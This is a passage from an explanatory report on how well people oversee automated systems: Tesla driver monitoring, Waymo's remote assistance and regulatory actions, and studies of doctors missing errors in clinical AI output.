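- The third examines how Tesla reports crashes to the government.

Tesla has tried to fix the visibility problem with a software update, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. Fog makes it hard for a driver to supervise the car, because it can hide a hazard from the driver as well as from the car's cameras.

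More deaths followed in 2026. In June, a Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. Another Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data showed driver assistance was engaged, but that redactions hid the details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes similar redactions in federal records. A system that was engaged did not necessarily cause the crash, and without the details outsiders cannot tell whether the driver had a chance to prevent it.

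### Can driver monitoring restore attention?

The main remedy is for the car to monitor the driver. The older method uses a sensor that detects small forces on the steering wheel, which show whether someone is holding the wheel but not whether they are looking at the road. Newer cars use a camera to estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointed and whether the eyelids are closed. Poor light, or anything that covers the face, can cause errors in these estimates. If the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may eventually slow down or lock the driver out of the system.

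Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is available even at Level 3, where drivers may look away. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it asks them to take over. These checks can detect a sleeping driver, but a driver absorbed in a film would pass them.

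Many Level 2 cars have weak monitoring. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. It rated 11 poor and one acceptable, and gave none its top rating of good.

The IIHS also published a study that year in which 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and received nearly 3,900 attention warnings while using Autopilot. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The drivers soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated. But they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of a warning, which suggests that some had learned how much inattention the system allowed.

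A better sensor would catch more of this behaviour, but looking at the road is only one step in a takeover. Victor and colleagues tested the later steps in a 2018 study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still crashed while looking straight at the object. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, but many seem to have trusted the car to avoid the object.

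Monitoring drivers is worthwhile because a driver looking at a phone has almost no chance of responding in time. But no camera can yet show whether a driver watching the road expects to have to act.

### The case for supervised automation

Supporters of supervised automation argue that software never gets drunk or sleepy and can monitor every direction at once, while the driver can correct its mistakes. Tesla's figures seem to support this. The company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use for the third quarter of 2025, compared with an American average of one per 702,000 miles.

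This comparison overstates the benefit. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Tesla's rule for counting crashes also differs from the one used for the national figure. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla data for road type and driver age, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over Teslas without it disappeared. A 2024 study by the IIHS and an affiliated institute found no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes.

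The evidence against these systems has gaps as well. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that happen within 30 seconds of the system being in use, but not how many miles people drive with it. Without the mileage, the 58 traffic violations could be a high rate or a very low one. Manufacturers also learn of crashes in different ways, and a company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will tend to report more crashes.

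Even a reliable crash rate would measure the car and driver together. Crashes that drivers prevented by taking over would not be counted, so a low rate could not show that the car was safe without a driver. To find out how much drivers contribute, researchers would need to know how often drivers take over and what would have happened if they hadn't.

The evidence is much better for automatic emergency braking than for partial automation. The IIHS has found that emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half. Drivers using it still do all the driving, so they have less opportunity to let their attention wander, while partial automation takes over the work that keeps them alert.

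A car that steers itself could help people who find driving tiring or difficult. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says the company's software "enables safer mobility" for older people. Osmonbekov (2026) replies in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that the people who need the software most may be the least able to supervise it. Tesla's advertisement features a 93-year-old driver, who must keep watching the road under the company's own conditions.

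### Are Level 3 cars still on sale?

Level 3 would avoid some of these problems, because drivers would not have to supervise a car that seldom needs them. But the two companies that sold it in Germany have largely given up on it. Mercedes introduced its system in 2022 and by the end of 2024 could offer it at up to 95 km/h. BMW followed in March 2024 with a system that worked at up to 60 km/h and cost €6,000. According to heise's *BMW removes Level 3 from 7 Series*, both companies dropped the option from the updated versions of their flagship saloons because few customers wanted it. S&P Global (2026) says such systems worked only in good weather on approved motorways and regularly switched themselves off.

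BMW was still developing the technology in November, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported the same month, in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), that Mercedes had also removed the Level 3 option from its updated EQS, the other model that had it. That appears to leave no Level 3 car in current production for European or American buyers.

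China is slowly moving the other way. Its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025. Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reports that one of them, the Arcfox AlphaS, runs as a pilot fleet on designated routes and had covered just over 150,000 kilometres by mid-October 2026. That is far too little driving to show how often a failed takeover leads to a serious crash. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that the carmaker BYD now has a permit to test Level 3 at up to that speed.

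BMW and Mercedes are instead selling more capable Level 2 systems, which are cheaper to build and work on more roads. BMW's motorway assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the top speed of its Level 3 system, but they must keep watching the road and remain fully responsible. Tesla hopes to do without a supervising driver. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027.

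## Who controls a car with nobody at the wheel?

A robotaxi has no driver who can take over. When its software cannot determine what to do, the car has to stop, proceed on the software's best estimate or contact a person who may be thousands of kilometres away. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars operate at Level 4, which means they do all the driving within a set area and set conditions and must bring themselves to a safe stop if something fails. Waymo writes the software and owns the cars, so it is both developer and deployer and can change or ground the whole fleet on its own.

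### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is advice that staff in a distant centre give to a driverless car when it requests help. Suppose a lorry is unloading in a Waymo car's lane. The car sends its camera views and a question about whether to wait or go round, and Waymo's software passes them to a free agent qualified to handle that kind of request. The agent studies the scene and either answers the question or suggests a path. The car checks a suggested path against its current sensor data, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. The same agent may handle requests from cars in different cities.

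In February 2026 Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they used staff to assist driverless vehicles. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, compared its agents to the dispatchers who advise human drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Its agents do not watch any car, and respond only when a car sends a request.

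The agents therefore step in only when a car requests help, so they cannot correct a mistake that the car has not detected. If a car fails to recognise a closed lane, for example, it will not request help with it. The cars also request help when they could safely carry on without it. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, they resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers.

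Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, though some would have been parked or charging. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty.

The median one-way signal delay was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. An agent also needs time to read the question and reply, which brings the total to several seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second, so an agent cannot help it avoid someone who steps into the road.

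When a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the agent's role was to deal with the aftermath. The girl had run out from between stopped cars near her school, and the car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked before hitting her, causing minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the agent, who was in Michigan, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

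### What the companies told Senator Markey

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the seven replies:

| Company | Where the agents work | Can they drive the car? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
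| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often agents help their cars, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's 70 agents are mostly idle or constantly busy. Motional came closest to answering. It said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and that this share has since fallen to about 6%, but these percentages do not show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell. Waymo also declined to describe any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part, calling the details confidential.

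Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims that their cars drive themselves. That may be true, but frequent help would not show that the cars were dangerous, since a car programmed to be cautious requests it more often. May Mobility objected that companies measure help sessions differently, so the figures could mislead. A regulator could solve that problem by defining what counts as a session.

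Tesla is the only one of the seven whose agents can drive the car, which they may do only as a last resort, starting from a near standstill, to move it out of a bad position. Delay matters more when agents drive than when they give advice, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h), a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

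About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. No other company in the group uses staff abroad. Markey's office considers the practice a safety risk because those agents have not passed an American driving test. Waymo says that it trains them in local road rules and that only its American staff handle collisions and other complex events.

### A wrong answer in Austin

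At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car drove past, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

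The car had done the right thing until a person gave it false information. Every company assured Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice, but his office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more convincing when an agent suggests a path, because the car can check whether anything is in the way. Waymo has published a video in which a car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is approaching. In Austin, however, the car requested help with the bus's signals because it could not interpret them with confidence. It had less to check the answer against, and the road ahead may well have been clear.

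Markey's office also asks whether the agent lacked an American licence or was looking at an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, because the agent worked in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The agent may have misread the image or answered too quickly. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months, and at first the software was to blame. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had designed the cars not to obstruct buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo fixed the software across its whole fleet between 5 and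 17 November and filed a recall in December.

That November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend its service during the hours when school buses pick up and drop off children. Waymo refused. The district's buses had cameras that recorded violations, and the district could report them, but it had no authority over the cars.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports that schools recorded a total of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March.

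### When many cars ask at once

Remote assistance works if few cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request for confirmation before crossing. So many requests arrived at once that the agents fell behind, and traffic built up behind cars waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

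If 500 cars sent a question at the same moment, and each of 70 agents took 30 seconds to answer one, the last car would wait more than three and a half minutes. On an ordinary day, the same 500 questions might be spread over several hours, and no car would have to wait. An average of 43 cars per agent is therefore a poor guide to waiting times in an emergency, when the questions tend to have the same cause and arrive together.

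Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It fixed the delay by giving the cars information about power cuts, so that they could proceed more decisively and consult people less often. That is sensible if the cars were nearly always right about dark signals, which Waymo can check from its records. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it can also reduce the number of robotaxis available when its agents are too busy.

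### Passengers, police and firefighters

A Waymo passenger can change the destination, call a support agent or ask the car to pull over. The car chooses where to stop, and the passenger cannot steer or brake. These controls are enough for a passenger who feels ill, but not for one whose car is driving dangerously at speed. In May 2026 a passenger posted that a Waymo had driven through cones on a freeway, swerved around trucks and sped away from police. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the passenger as having "felt utterly helpless".

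Rules that California approved in April 2026 give police officers and firefighters more formal powers over driverless cars. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that officials can also electronically order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a company whose cars ignore the order may have its permit restricted or suspended. Since the car has no driver to ticket, police can cite the company for a traffic violation.

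These powers suit a large fire better than a single car about to drive over a hose. To stop one car, an officer still has to signal by hand and rely on the car to recognise the signal. One Waymo followed an officer's directions at a junction, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its software for such junctions on 6 November.

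### The freeway orders

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, Arizona. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

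Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that some cars entered construction zones because they failed to recognise them, and others because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo updated the software in June and made more remote assistance available to any car that still ended up in a construction zone. Its cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and passengers could take freeway trips again from late July.

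The repair did not fix the problem. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to get round highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

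California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited two closed-lane incidents, and three more followed on 9 November, before the ban.

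Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere. California's order did not apply in other states, but Waymo's cars use the same software there. The pause affected five of the company's 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its cars could still use city streets, and the company continued to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

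On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes. It had no repair ready, and as of 30 November it was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on one. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that before the cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

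The DMV has effective control in the sense that its order kept the cars off the freeways. It can give such an order without understanding the fault, but it has to learn of the incidents first, and it can have trouble judging whether a repair will work. In May and June, Waymo decided both to stop and to resume, but this time it has to convince the DMV before it can resume.

A regulator that relies on a company for evidence can also be misled. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is the standard way for a driverless car to make itself safe, but here it made her injuries worse because the software had misjudged the type of collision. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying among other things that the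 company had not shown officials the footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year.

### Can less human control mean fewer injuries?

The argument for driverless cars is that people drive badly. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, adds that the company puts the reduction at 95% for crashes causing serious injury or death.

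To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo divides the number of crashes its cars were in, whoever caused them, by the miles they drove with nobody at the wheel. It estimates a human crash rate for the same cities from police reports and official mileage data, and adjusts that rate for the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to account for crashes that are never reported to the police, which by one national estimate include about a third of crashes with injuries.

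The result depends partly on these adjustments, which Waymo makes itself. But a modest error in the human crash rate could not explain a gap of 82%. If Waymo had overestimated the human rate by half, and the true figure was 67 crashes instead of 100, its cars would still have had 73% fewer. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and also found a large gap, with 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Insurers pay these claims according to fault, so this measure has different weaknesses from a count of crashes.

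The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo's cars may therefore be much safer than the average driver but only somewhat safer than a sober, attentive one in a new car. In the Santa Monica crash, Waymo estimated that its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the girl. Using its own model, the company also estimated that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

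Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be normal over 270 million miles, and one or two more or fewer could be chance.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision, so they had no effect on the 82%. Past results are also a weaker guide to a fleet than to a population of human drivers, who do not all get worse on the same day. A fleet's good record does not rule out a faulty software release later, like the one in August 2025 that introduced the school bus fault into more than 3,000 cars.

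Even so, there is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people, and it comes from a system in which nobody can take over in an emergency. A passenger with a brake pedal might have stopped the car that drove through the cones. But across half a million rides a week, passengers with pedals would also brake for no good reason, and some would cause crashes. As with review, the safer the car is, the fewer wrong interventions it takes to cancel out the useful ones.

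That argument concerns moment-to-moment control, not the DMV's power to close freeways to the fleet or a school district having some say over the hours when its buses are loading. The 82% figure measures the cars and the remote agents together, so it doesn't show whether the agents make the cars safer. Waymo logs every exchange between the cars and the agents, so it could work out how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake and how often it caused one, as in Austin.

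## Does a doctor's review catch the mistakes of clinical AI?

A doctor who reviews an AI system's output usually has more time than a driver, and has trained for years in the task. Licensing bodies count on this. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American authorities that license doctors, wrote in 2024 that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI", according to Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*

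Researchers have tested whether doctors catch an AI system's mistakes by planting errors in its advice and measuring how often the doctors still reach the right answer.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a scale called BI-RADS. The grade helps decide what happens next, from a routine appointment in a year or two to a biopsy. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

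| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were also more easily drawn towards a grade that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests.

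Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment could not show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have graded correctly without one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study, published in July 2026, in which ten readers assessed a set of mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers (about ten) alone but only 39% (five or six) with the AI.

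The AI's false alarms did not make readers less accurate. In 14 cases, the tool had marked something suspicious although the woman had no cancer. The median reader correctly cleared only 21% of these hard cases alone, but 39% with the AI. The tool scored each mark out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that would otherwise have worried them. On one normal mammogram, where the highest score was 35, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI and two did with it.

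Cameras tracked the readers' eyes during both rounds. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for less time. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers, Taib and colleagues, as saying that these changes appeared only when the AI was wrong. But the changes were small, and the readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found unaided. They may have looked at many of these cancers and decided they were probably harmless because the AI had not marked them.

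Both experiments included far more AI errors than a radiologist would normally see. This makes the errors easier to study but also gives readers more chances to notice that the system is unreliable. Cancers missed by the AI would be much rarer in a real screening programme, and the low-prevalence effect would probably make them harder to spot.

### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

Diagnosing from a patient's history leaves more room for argument than grading an image. It also gives a doctor more ways to catch a mistake, since a wrong diagnosis may not fit the symptoms or test results. In a trial published in NEJM AI in April 2026, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested whether AI-trained doctors would catch such mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on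 language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically.

The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or ignore them and use conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

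Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Participants who received sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of the list in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. Some summaries of the trial quote only the narrower measure of how often the top diagnosis was right.

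These averages include three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap could be due to sound advice raising scores rather than flawed advice lowering them.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 medical students in the early stages of learning diagnosis, including a comparison group that saw no AI explanation. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it, so at least for these beginners, the harm came from the bad advice rather than from missing out on good advice.

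Wrong information might have this effect whether it comes from an AI system or a person. A doctor who reads in a referral letter that a patient has pneumonia may also be slow to consider a blood clot in the lung. If AI advice works the same way, the doctors in Pakistan were not deferring to a machine in particular, and a course about AI was unlikely to protect them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same wrong advice and telling one of them that it came from a colleague, but none of the trials described here did so.

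The reason a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis matters more for how to train doctors than for how much to rely on their review, because the patient receives the wrong diagnosis either way. An AI system can also repeat the same mistake to every doctor in a hospital, while a careless referral letter misleads only its readers.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

Doctors might miss single errors but still notice when a system breaks down altogether. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants, who classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave an answer for every recording. The researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation.

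They then lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that, and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a graph from a different recording than the one being played, as an extra clue that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were not simply copying the AI, since that would have earned them a score of zero on the last ten recordings. But they did worse than the AI alone would have in the first block, and worse than people judging without it in the other three.

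Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. This technique, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is meant to prevent anchoring on the AI's answer, but it did not improve accuracy here. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but hospitals have little reason to expect much from the technique alone.

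The participants who judged first had the information they needed. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they could still hear the difference between a normal heart and an abnormal one. A participant who was right about three recordings in four, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would have disagreed with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings and seven or eight of the last ten.

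A disagreement with the AI shows that one side is wrong, but not which one. These participants became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on, although the answers were no less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed changes in the system.

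Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers found that experience made no difference, but with so few experienced doctors they could easily have missed an effect. A cardiologist with a patient in the room could also take a history or order an ultrasound scan. But they would be busier and would not be taking part in an experiment, and a real fault might be subtler than an AI that is always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect this kind of failure because they can see results from many patients at once.

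### Errors in AI-written notes

Doctors also use language models to write. A model can turn an emergency doctor's abbreviated notes into a discharge summary, which explains to the family and the next doctor what happened and what to do. The doctor then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information that GPT-4o generated for simulated patients. They detected only 15.8% of its hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They were no better at finding potentially more harmful errors. Senior doctors might do better, but junior doctors write much of a hospital's paperwork.

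*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts, and compared each unedited draft with the version the doctor signed.

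The drafts contained 22 additions that nothing in the child's record supported, and the doctors removed 18 of them. The model also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors corrected only 6. The difference between the two correction rates is too large to attribute to chance, even with such small numbers.

An invented symptom stands out to a doctor who has just examined the child because it conflicts with what they remember, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation may not conflict with anything they remember. In an emergency note, for example, "RA" might stand for room air, right arm or rheumatoid arthritis, and a doctor who is skimming could miss the wrong one if the sentence still sounds medical. To catch the error, the doctor has to check what the abbreviation meant in the original note.

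The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left in 16 wrong expansions. A hospital that tracked only how often its staff changed something would have missed those errors and concluded that the doctors were reviewing carefully. None of the errors in the final records was seriously consequential, though 117 cases are too few to rule out a rare disaster. Families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the conventional ones.

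Outside a trial, doctors may not read every draft closely. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly, mostly through ChatGPT. The users said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Almost two-thirds had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care, such as a wrong dose.

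Users who trusted the AI more checked less of its output. This may have been reasonable if they used it for simpler documents or had found fewer mistakes. But people who check less also find fewer mistakes, so they can keep trusting the AI even if their trust is misplaced. The real share of documents checked may be below 70%, since people tend to overstate how careful they are.

Some AI text takes so long to check that review may cancel out the benefit. Ashoo points out that a doctor can quickly look up whether a cited study exists. But the doctor may have to redo the analysis to work out whether a model has weighed several studies correctly and whether its conclusion fits a particular patient.

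### Doctors who make too little of good advice

A doctor who learned from these experiments to distrust AI could make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine on written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as conventional sources, while others had only conventional sources. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the field, that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

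The doctors with GPT-4 therefore had access to a model that could do much better than they did, but they gained almost nothing from it. Some probably saw a correct answer and stuck with their own. Others may never have seen one, because the researchers wrote a careful prompt for the model-only test, while the doctors typed whatever questions occurred to them. We can't tell these explanations apart from the trial's results, and newer models may be easier to use well. But in the heart-sound experiment, the AI gave everyone a plain answer that was right 90% of the time, and participants still scored only 81% in the first block.

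Editing can also make a good draft worse. At a large hospital in South Korea, six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 patients by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same patients. Other doctors, who had not written any of the notes, rated them from 1 to 5. According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, the edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones for completeness (4.23 against 4.03) and correctness (4.38 against 4.20). But the unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, so the doctors had apparently cut material that the raters thought useful. The 0.11 difference is small, and a shorter note can justify losing a little detail.

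Doctors do benefit from AI when they can check its advice by looking. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the live video, and the doctor then moves the camera closer to check. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which such software raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor can dismiss a mistaken mark in a few seconds, but if the software misses a growth, the doctor has to find it unprompted.

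Doctors may become worse at catching AI's mistakes after using it routinely. In one before-and-after study in Sánchez's review, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else, such as a change in the patients or the doctors' workload, may explain the drop. If the drop does reflect deskilling, using the software makes doctors less able to catch the adenomas it misses, and a hospital that measured only AI-assisted procedures would not detect the decline.

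### A warning light for doubtful advice

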